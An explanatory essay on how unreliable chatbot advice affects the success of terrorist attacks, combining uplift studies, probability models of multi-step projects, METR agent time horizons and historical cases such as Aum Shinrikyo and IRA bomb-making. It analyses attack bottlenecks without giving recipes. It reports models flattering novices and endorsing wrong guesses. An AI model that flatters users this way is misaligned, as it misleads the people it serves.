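# How Unreliable Assistance Changes the Risk of AI-Enabled Attacks

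## What does unreliable AI help mean, and what is it compared with?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in ordinary language and can guide people through tasks they have never done before, such as filing a tax return or repairing a car. In principle, they could also help someone carry out part of a terrorist attack. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Most of the published work is about biological weapons, but the same questions arise for other kinds of attack.

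Chatbots are often right, but they sometimes make mistakes, leave things out, or refuse requests. Such help could raise an attacker's chance of success, make no difference to it, or lower it by misleading the attacker.

Some writers hold that a chatbot's errors protect the public, because an attacker needs everything to go right. The biodefence scholar Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that people without training cannot judge an AI system's guidance, that this guidance can contain errors that make the whole effort fail, and that a weapons project has many stages, each of which requires different skills and can fail in different ways. The argument is older than chatbots. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, a summary of a talk by Michael Levi on his book about nuclear terrorism, reports him making the same point, that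 plotters must succeed at every stage while defenders need to succeed at only one. A review from the Arms Control Association says Levi calls this the "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", meaning that what can go wrong for the terrorist might well go wrong.

Others reply that help only has to be good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) accept that written instructions alone are unlikely to turn a beginner into an expert. But they argue that a beginner who can go back to the chatbot after each setback could become "good enough" at laboratory work to pose a potential threat. The Irish Republican Army expressed a similar view in 1984, when it said "we only have to be lucky once" after failing to kill the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher.

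Levi was answering that statement, but the two positions are compatible. The IRA was counting attempts, and a group that can keep trying needs only one to succeed. Levi was counting the stages inside a single attempt, where one failure is enough to end it. An attacker who gets only one attempt is in Levi's position, and each additional attempt brings them closer to the IRA's.

A chatbot's errors don't necessarily protect the public. Attacks are hard if every stage must work, but people without a chatbot also make mistakes at every stage. If the chatbot removes more of those mistakes than it adds, their chances of success go up, however many mistakes remain.

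### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the usual word for the change in what a person can achieve with AI, compared with the same person without it. The baseline is what people achieve with the internet and other ordinary sources but no AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) includes the baseline in its definition, under which a model uplifts users if they perform better with it than with internet-only resources. A person who has done a task once is no longer new to it, so in practice researchers compare one group that has the internet with another that has the internet and a chatbot.

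Suppose that 100 amateurs try to replace the clutch in a car using the internet, and 10 succeed. Another 100 also have a chatbot, and 15 succeed. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so here it is 15% divided by 10%, or 1.5. It would still be 1.5 if the chatbot had given bad advice to most of the 85 people who failed. Now suppose that the chatbot is far better, right 19 times out of 20, but both groups can also watch repair videos that are just as good. If 10 people succeed in each group, the ratio is 1. A ratio below 1 would mean that the chatbot had caused some people to fail who would have succeeded without it.

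Neither a chatbot's accuracy nor a comparison with experts measures its uplift. Comparing it with experts shows how much it can do, but not what its users could have done without it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for measuring a model's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative, which for most people is the internet.

Early sceptics thought a chatbot would add very little because it could only repeat what a search engine would have found, Transformer recounts. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told the publication that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting the information in one piece, and searching for the pieces oneself and probably failing. Anthropic similarly argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, so a person without AI also has to work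 from unreliable information, and that a website cannot help in real time when something goes wrong halfway through. A person can post the problem on a forum, but any answer will come later, from someone who may wonder why they are asking.

A chatbot that answers follow-up questions can also agree with a user's wrong guess and then build on it, whereas a mistake on a web page stays the same whatever the reader thinks. The internet also offers material that a text conversation does not, such as video. Transformer reports that participants in a laboratory trial with 153 novices often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The baseline is also changing, since ordinary web searches now return AI-written summaries. A comparison group with the internet but no AI is therefore becoming somewhat artificial, although researchers still need one to find out what AI adds.

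### How advice goes wrong

"Unreliable" covers several different faults, and they do different things to the person on the receiving end.

A missing step is hard to notice because nothing looks wrong. A chatbot might explain an oil change clearly and correctly but never mention adding new oil. Human authors leave steps out too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that written instructions never fully record what their authors know, so the baseline shares some of this fault with the AI.

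A confident falsehood is a wrong statement made in the same tone as a right one, so the user can't tell from the tone that it is wrong. For example, a chatbot might say how tightly to fasten a bolt but give a figure that is for a different engine or is made up.

A chatbot can also choose wrongly between real options. For example, two repair kits might each fit some car, and the chatbot recommends the one that does not fit the user's car. A quick search may not expose the mistake, because the user will find plenty of pages confirming that the kit exists and works. Rodriguez and colleagues read conversations between novices and models from mid-2025 and found consequential mistakes of this kind. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make them. Findings about unreliability can therefore become outdated within a year.

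The same question can also get different answers on different tries, and a clumsily worded question can get a worse answer than a careful one. Differences due to wording affect beginners most, because they do not know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much less well than the 2026 models did.

An answer can also be partial because the model refuses to give information that it may well be able to provide. A chatbot might explain how to remove a steering wheel but decline to discuss the airbag inside it. Anthropic describes safeguards that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of potentially harmful information. The company removed those safeguards when it tested how much Claude helped people draft attack plans, to measure the most the model could do. A member of the public using the ordinary product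 may therefore get less help than such a test shows. Refusals are also easier to spot than the other faults because the user usually knows that something is missing, and roughly where.

### Errors, skills and users

A critical error makes the whole effort fail unless someone finds and corrects it. A recoverable error wastes time or money, but the person can notice it and fix it. In an oil change, driving off without refilling the oil is a critical error because it ruins the engine, while buying the wrong filter is a recoverable error that means another trip to the shop. The outcome that matters is end-to-end success, which means completing every required step. A single uncorrected critical error prevents it, however good the other advice is. For this reason, the biodefence experts who graded the plans in Anthropic's trials used a rubric covering the key steps, and the company reported critical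 failures separately from the overall scores.

Whether an error delays an attempt or ends it depends partly on the circumstances of the person who makes it. Someone who gets the wrong part for a car repair can recover if they have a second car and a free weekend, but will miss their trip if they must leave tonight.

Advice can also be entirely correct and still fail, because some tasks require tacit knowledge. This is skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to put into words, such as a mechanic's feel for a bolt that is about to strip. At the Wilson Center, Levi disputed the idea that instructions on the internet make a bomb easy to build by pointing out that a person can own the car manuals and still be unable to build a car in the garage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet weapons plant that had extensive written instructions and on-site help from the people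 who had designed the product, and still took five years to make it. She argues that some of the knowledge lay in individuals and some in teams and in the way an organisation worked, so no one person could have written it all down.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They place the skills on a spectrum from manual routines, which a beginner can learn in days with supervision or weeks without, to diagnosing failures that no document covers, which takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but doubt that a dangerous outcome always requires it, and note that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of user error. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably reply that a project has many stages, and that ease at one is little evidence that the others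 are easy.

The arguments from tacit knowledge and from errors are easily confused, but they lead to different predictions. Better models will help novices if they fail because the advice is wrong, but a flawless chatbot would not help much if they fail because they lack hands-on skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that even instructions without errors would be hard for a novice to use. Götting suggested a third possibility to Transformer, that people may call some knowledge tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. If so, a language model could supply part of it.

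The same error also affects novices and experts differently. If AI advice includes removing a part that the car does not have, a mechanic will recognise the mistake, but a first-time owner may spend an afternoon looking for the part. Transformer reviewed tests in which experts tried to get dangerous help from models of late 2025 and early 2026. It concludes that models generally speed up experts and actively confuse novices through flattery, a lack of detail and poor strategic judgement. Experts must still try the advice out in practice, but they start with some idea of what a right answer looks like. However, they also need less help to begin with, so it is not obvious in advance which group gains more.

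### Best performance and reliability

Reliability is how often a system's help is right across repeated tries and varied wording, as distinct from the best it can do. Most published test scores reveal little about it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to measure the difference between a model's reliability and its best performance. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and put them repeatedly to 18 models.

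The five best models could evidently do the tasks, but not every time. They answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their average dropped to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the one-in-four score and the every-time score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

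These figures don't measure how often models give wrong technical advice. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, so it is harder for models than a random set of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and none of the questions involved weapons. The exam does show how much a good single-try score can overstate a model's consistency, even for the strongest models of late 2026.

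Which of the three scores matters depends on what the user needs and how many times they can ask. Someone who asks one question once can expect roughly the single-try score, while someone who needs the right answer every time is closer to the 86%. Someone who can ask four times benefits from the 100% only if they can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

### Three things on which the answer turns

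The value of unreliable help to an attacker depends a good deal on circumstances outside the chatbot. One is failure tolerance, the number of failed attempts an attacker can make before running out of money or time, getting hurt, or being discovered. For example, an amateur mechanic with a scrapyard car can ruin three clutches and learn from each, but one with a single car and no savings has to stop after ruining the first.

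Verification means finding out whether advice is right, by using what one already knows, consulting another source or trying the advice. If done in time, it turns critical errors into recoverable ones. Its opposite is overreliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. Researchers who study how people work with machines also discuss this as automation bias. An example is a driver who follows a satnav into a river despite being able to see the road ahead.

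The last is access to repeated tries or to several models. If a chatbot errs at random, asking again may produce the right answer, and a second chatbot may catch the first one's mistake. This works less well when errors are correlated, meaning that models tend to get the same questions wrong, because the models may then agree on a wrong answer.

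## How do errors add up over the steps of an attack?

Michael Levi's argument that plotters must succeed at every stage has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a project has n steps, that all of them must work, and that success at one has no effect on success at another. The chance of end-to-end success is then the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Someone with a 60% chance of succeeding at each of five steps has a 7.8% chance of completing all five (0.6^5 ≈ 0.078). They will fail at the whole project about 12 times in 13, even though they will probably manage any given step.

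Now suppose this person has an adviser who raises their chance at each of four steps from 60% to 80%, but misleads them on the fifth, where their chance falls from 60% to 30%. Their overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12.3%. The risk ratio is about 1.6, so the adviser improves their overall chance despite halving it at one step.

Bad enough advice on the fifth step would cancel the gains from the other four. The attacker has a 41% chance of getting through the four improved steps, so a chance of about 19% at the fifth would bring their overall chance back to the original 7.8%. If the advice lowers their chance at the fifth step any further, they would have done better alone.

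The break-even point depends on how much the adviser helps with the other steps. Raising a step's success rate from 60% to 80% multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.33, so improving four steps multiplies it by 3.16. The fifth step's success rate can therefore fall from 60% to about 19% before the attacker is worse off than without the adviser. If the adviser had improved only one other step, the break-even point would be 45%, and even moderately bad advice on the fifth step would have lowered the attacker's overall chance.

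### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

An adviser who brings all five steps to 70% gives the attacker a 16.8% overall chance of success. The adviser in the example, with four steps at 80% and one at 30%, also averages 70% per step, but the overall chance is 12.3%. A third adviser might raise four steps to 86% and cut the fifth to 6%. The average is still 70%, ten points higher than without help, but the overall chance is 3.3%, less than half the attacker's chance alone.

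In the extreme case, an uncorrected critical error reduces the chance of completing one step to zero, so the whole attack fails. A chatbot that scores 95% on a test may therefore be useless to someone who needed one of the answers it got wrong. The score alone doesn't show whether its mistakes were critical or recoverable.

Help on steps that were already easy adds little. Perfect advice on a step with a 90% chance of success can raise the overall chance by at most a ninth. Suppose four steps each have a 90% chance and one has a 10% chance, which gives an overall chance of 6.6%. Perfect help on all four easy steps would raise this to 10%. Raising only the hard step, from 10% to 20%, would raise it to 13.1%. A chatbot could therefore answer a wide range of questions very well and still give little uplift, if most of those questions are about things people can already do.

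Extra steps make a project harder, but they also magnify small improvements in the chance of success at each step. Someone with a 60% chance at each of 20 steps would complete them all about once in 27,000 attempts. Raising the chance at every step to 80% brings the overall chance to 1.2%, which is more than 300 times higher. A long project can therefore have a large risk ratio even though success remains very unlikely.

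### The O-ring theory

Economists know this pattern from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), which models production where a mistake at any one task can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. In Kremer's formula, output depends on the workers' quality at each task, multiplied together. Quality means the share of its full value that the product keeps, on average, after the worker has done the task. A quality of 95% can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value. Only the first corresponds to a critical error.

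Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Kremer also shows that improving one task is worth most when the other tasks go well, so firms with skilled workers will pay the most for another skilled worker. Similarly, good advice on four steps of a five-step attack does not supply a missing answer on the fifth, but it does make that answer more valuable.

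The same holds for an attacker. Raising the chance of success on one step from 60% to 80% adds 2.6 percentage points to the overall chance of success for someone with a 60% chance on each of the other four steps, and 13.1 points for someone with a 90% chance on each. The risk ratio is 1.33 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference. The larger gain in the second case is a reason to worry about help for capable people who have one gap in their skills.

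Kremer uses the theory to explain how small differences in workers' skill could produce very large differences in income between countries, though he accepts that these income differences may have several causes. His evidence covers wages, firms and national income, so it does not establish how closely an attack follows the formula.

### Where the product model goes wrong

The 7.8% figure is correct only if the steps are independent, and they rarely are. If all we know is that each of five steps works 60% of the time, the chance that all five work could be anything from zero to 60%. It would be 60% if the same attackers succeeded at every step, and zero if every attacker failed at least one.

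Skill usually carries over from one step to the next, which raises the true chance of completing every step above the product of the averages. Suppose that half of a group of attackers have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 30% chance. The average at each step is 60%, as before, but 29.6% of the group will complete all five steps, nearly four times the product of the averages. Almost all the successes come from the capable half. Multiplying the average success rates of a mixed group therefore makes the project look harder than it is for the people most likely to complete it.

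Dependence between steps can also lower the overall chance of success. An unnoticed fault in one step may spoil a later one. Researchers who test each step from a fresh start will miss this and overestimate the overall chance. Multiplying the chances for each step gives the right answer only if each one is the chance of success given what the earlier steps actually produced.

Attackers may also be able to skip a step or pay someone else to do it. Dropping one of the five 60% steps raises the overall chance from 7.8% to 13%. If the dropped step is the one on which the adviser is wrong, the bad advice does no harm and the chance rises to 41%. Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, similarly argues that a problem at one point reduces output substantially if the inputs are complements, meaning that one can't easily replace another. However, paying someone else is itself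 a step that can fail.

The product model also assumes that any failure ends the project, but people can often keep what they have finished and redo only the step that failed. A step that works 60% of the time takes 1.67 tries on average, so five such steps take 8.3 tries, compared with about 30 if every failure sent the attacker back to the beginning. With the adviser from the example, the four improved steps take 1.25 tries each and the fifth takes 3.33, which also adds up to 8.3. The adviser therefore doesn't change the average number of tries, despite raising the chance of success in a single attempt by more than half, and the break-even success rate for the fifth step rises from 19% to 30%. These figures assume that the attacker notices each failure immediately and is able to try again, which depends on their failure tolerance.

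When a mistake destroys earlier work, the step at which it happens also matters. Kremer considers a version of the theory in which workers perform the tasks in sequence and a mistake ruins the item. Later mistakes destroy a more valuable item, so the best workers end up at the last stages. By the same reasoning, bad advice on the last step of an attack wastes more work than equally bad advice on the first.

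### AI agents working alone

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking many actions in a row without a person choosing each one. Researchers seldom have a list of the steps whose success rates they could multiply, but they can use the length of the task instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures length by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to estimate each agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

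Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning it is equally likely to fail in each minute that the task would take a human. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 12.5% chance of completing a three-hour one. This is the product model again, with each hour as a step that has a 50% chance of success.

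By the same rule, the length of task that the agent can do at any other success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). That is about a third of the 50% horizon for a success rate of 80%, and about one seventieth for 99%. Ord took the model's rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

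The model fit people less well. Ord noted that the human testers succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the data may mix strong and weak testers, as in the mixed group of attackers above.

The prediction of a third was close for the best agent of early 2025 but has become less accurate since. The table compares it with METR's measurements. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) quotes those for GPT-5 in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform*. The rest come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which compiles METR's published data.

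| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1 hour 35 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1 hour 54 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes |

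For the four later agents, the 80% horizon is between a fifth and a tenth of the 50% horizon. The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its 50% horizon. Even at the low end of that range, its 80% horizon of 70 minutes would be only 22% of its 50% horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could also move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although an error that changed every time by the same factor would leave the ratio between the two horizons unchanged.

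Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve to the data. The curve has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at about 15% of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the recent measurements. Agents are worse than Ord's first model predicted at tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better at longer ones.

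*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't establish that an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at the next moment, falls as it gets further into a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curves even if the hazard within each task is constant. Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, and Zhao found no agent for which they showed a falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's older data, the repeated runs suggested a rising hazard, as if errors compounded, but this result depends on assumptions that the data can't verify. It could also mean that the time a human takes is a rough measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

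There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% average success rate may therefore always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. If a project requires a step at which the agent always fails, the project will fail, whatever the agent's average success rate.

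The models' predictions differ most at very high reliability, which matters most for long projects. An agent that had to complete 20 independent steps in a row would succeed 82% of the time if it were 99% reliable on each, and about 1% of the time if it were 80% reliable. Ord points out that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because estimating it would require many more very short tasks.

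METR updated its measurements to cover newer models in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best of these models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon is still between a tenth and a fifth of the 50% horizon, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could do tasks of four to eight hours at 80% reliability. If the hazard were constant, its 80% horizon would be 13 hours.

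These horizons come mainly from software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information themselves. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's software tasks do not cover hands-on work, so nobody can estimate from its curves the chance of success at the steps of an attack that require such work.

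## Why did terrorists' technical efforts fail before AI?

The main evidence about the hands-on work that METR's tasks leave out is historical. Terrorists attempted technically difficult attacks long before chatbots existed, and many failed. Whether AI advice would have made those attempts succeed depends on why they failed.

Suppose an amateur tries to replace a car's clutch and fails. The manual may have skipped a step, so information was missing, or it may have described a different model without the amateur noticing, so the information was wrong. The amateur may have understood the manual but never used a spanner before. If two friends shared the job, poor organisation may have led each to assume that the other had tightened the bolts. Or the police may have towed the car away before the work was finished.

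A chatbot could supply missing information, and it could correct wrong information or add more of it. It can coach someone who is practising, but they must still do the practice. It can help much less when members of a group hide their mistakes from each other, or when the police have just searched their workshop.

### Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, had decided that the cult should hasten the end of the world. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asked why a wealthy, highly motivated group with dedicated staff never made a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale.

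A decade later, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) re-examined the case in *Aum Shinrikyo*, using new interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the Japanese authorities had apparently never questioned these leaders in detail about the biological programme, because the chemical programme was the one that had hurt people.

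The cult Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research on viruses, and another senior member was a doctor. Between 1990 and 1993, the cult tried to produce two biological agents in bulk and sprayed what it made around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace. No one is known to have been harmed, including cult members who accidentally inhaled the material.

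Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain of either organism, a critical early error that would have made all its later work pointless. The cult also had trouble with contamination during production, and its spraying equipment worked badly. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had solved one of these problems, another would probably have stopped it.

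Lack of the right expertise was part of the problem. The cult's lead biologist had trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one the work required. When presenting his team's study, published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig said that such work needs "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

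But the cult also had plain evidence that it was failing. It tested its first product on mice, which showed no ill effects. One member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and did not become ill. The cult sprayed it over the city anyway. Its members could have discovered their critical error, which would have been the first step towards correcting it.

Poor organisation probably explains some of this. CNAS reports that the leaders who ran the weapons projects exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Rosenau argues that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group is a bad place for scientific judgement. Asahara eventually concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

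A chatbot would probably have added little here, because the cult hardly needed to be told that healthy mice were a sign of failure. Transformer found that recent models flatter novices, and a chatbot that did this would have given the cult more encouragement when it already had too much.

The police also disrupted the cult's work, partly by accident. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a weapons plant on the land. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig's team called the police's pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", but found that occasional police action made the cult shelve its programmes several times. Bleek adds that the cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that someone could trace the purchase. If so, secrecy may also explain the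 bad starting material.

The police also missed a good chance to investigate the cult in 1993, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

### Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme

The same cult did kill people with a chemical weapon. In 1994 it released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, targeting the judges in a commercial dispute it was involved in. The judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building, according to Fox News' *Study*, a report on Danzig's findings. In 1995 the cult released the gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000.

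This programme also had many faults. Bleek reports that the cult tried to assassinate individuals with several other chemicals and failed every time, and it never learned to release any of its weapons precisely. These errors were less damaging than the ones in the biological work, because gas that drifts to the wrong building can still kill the people inside. In Kremer's terms, the faults only reduced the product's value, whereas a harmless strain ruins it however well the remaining steps go.

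The chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, the same atmosphere and the same police force to worry about, so poor organisation and police action cannot fully explain why only the biological one failed. Danzig's explanation is that a trained chemist can "follow the recipe", while biology depends more on practical feel. His team's rule of thumb was that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. However, different specialists ran the two programmes, which may also account for some of the difference.

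Danzig's team attributes much of the cult's eventual success to persistence. After its first biological agent failed, the cult tried another. When that failed too, it returned to the first, while also working on chemicals. Danzig compared such groups to players of Russian roulette, who keep pulling the trigger until "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded".

Rosenau and Bleek draw different lessons from the cult's failure. To Rosenau, it suggests that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than people often claim. Bleek agrees, but thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and that future groups may be less inept. Rosenau's own point about cults supports this worry, because if a paranoid atmosphere contributed to the failure, a more level-headed group with the same money would have got further.

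### What manuals leave out

The political scientist Michael Kenney spent five months doing fieldwork on Islamist militancy in Britain and Spain, interviewing militants and dozens of police and intelligence officials. His 2010 National Institute of Justice article, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge by their Greek names. *Techne* is technical knowledge that people can write down as explicit steps, and it is the same everywhere. *Métis* is practical knowledge that people gain only by doing, and it varies from place to place. It is close to tacit knowledge but broader, since it includes knowing a city, its language and the habits of its police.

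Kenney's best example compares two British plots. In 2007, a group that included medical doctors tried and failed to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow. The men who bombed London's transport system in 2005, whom Kenney describes as petty criminals, killed 52 people and themselves. Practical experience evidently mattered more than a good education. The 2005 bombers had grown up in Britain and knew how to get around and buy what they needed without attracting attention. The Madrid train bombers of 2004 had lived in Spain for years, and several had experience and contacts from drug trafficking.

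Fighting experience did not always prepare terrorists for technical work either. Two of the September 11 hijackers were veterans of the war in Bosnia whom al-Qaeda had originally chosen as pilots. They struggled to learn English, complete flight training and even rent a flat in California, and al-Qaeda instead made men who had lived in Germany the pilots.

Kenney concludes that people get a knack for terrorism from practice and not from documents, "no matter how detailed their instructions and accurate their recipes". If he is right, correcting every error in a manual or a chatbot's advice would leave most of the problem unsolved, because terrorists would still lack practice.

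His evidence is suggestive, but he compares a handful of plots that differed in many ways. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, so they may have had better technical instruction than the doctors as well as more street sense. He also did not measure how much anyone had learned from a manual. Written instructions do have some influence. *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025) notes that one type of bomb became especially popular among extremists after a magazine linked to al-Qaeda published instructions in 2010, though its popularity does not show that attacks using it succeeded.

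A chatbot can also provide some of what Kenney calls métis. It can translate, and it can explain how renting a flat works in a foreign country. It is much less clear that a chatbot can teach hands-on skills.

Practice also exposes plotters. Building and testing weapons makes noise, smells and rubbish, which neighbours and police may notice. Kenney reports that some militants therefore don't let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb until the last day of training. This is safer for the group, but the students leave with little practice and make more mistakes, which also attract the police.

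### Groups that learned from their failures

Some groups got past this stage. *Aptitude for Destruction* (Jackson et al., RAND, 2005) studies how five of them learned: Aum Shinrikyo, the Provisional IRA, the Lebanese group Hizballah, the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah and the radical environmentalist movement. It divides learning into acquiring information, interpreting it, passing it on to the right people and storing it. A manual helps with acquiring and storing information. Interpreting means working out what a result implies and what to change, and a manual is little help with that when the reader has a problem its author did not foresee.

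When the IRA decided to build its own mortars, it reportedly took its information from military reference books. Some early shells flew off course and killed civilians, some landed without exploding, and others blew up in the tube and killed the people firing them. The IRA's engineers watched what went wrong, experimented and changed the design. Years later, the group used mortars to attack the prime minister's residence in Downing Street and to kill nine police officers at a station in Newry.

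Early in the IRA's campaign, its bombs killed more of its own members than the British Army did, but the number of members who died per bombing later fell sharply. Almost half of the 38 bombs that Jemaah Islamiyah set on Christmas Eve 2000 did not go off, but its later bombs were much more reliable. RAND credits such improvements to training, reviews of what had gone wrong, and specialists who built many bombs.

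RAND also describes a case where expert advice was wrong for the people using it. Hizballah's state sponsors gave it missiles and taught its fighters how to use them, but the method they taught left the fighters exposed to counterattack, so Hizballah had to develop its own. Hizballah had enough fighters, supplies and time to recover from the bad advice, but a smaller group might not have survived it.

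These cases show that a group can start with books and become competent through its own trial and error. RAND chose groups with a reputation for innovation and did not study poor learners in detail, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Many other groups carried out one or a few attacks before they broke up or the police arrested them.

### Secrecy and teamwork

Much larger organisations than Aum Shinrikyo have also failed with biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing them is slow, difficult and expensive, and that the results rarely match the investment. She bases much of this on interviews with people who worked on the American and Soviet programmes. The figures below come from *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's collection of extracts from the book.

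| Programme | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | About $35 billion | Several working weapons, but its main research effort never got beyond exploration |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations only |
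| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The states were mostly trying to build military arsenals, which is harder than carrying out a single attack. Still, all of them could afford scientists and laboratories, so a shortage of documents or equipment was probably not the main reason for their poor results.

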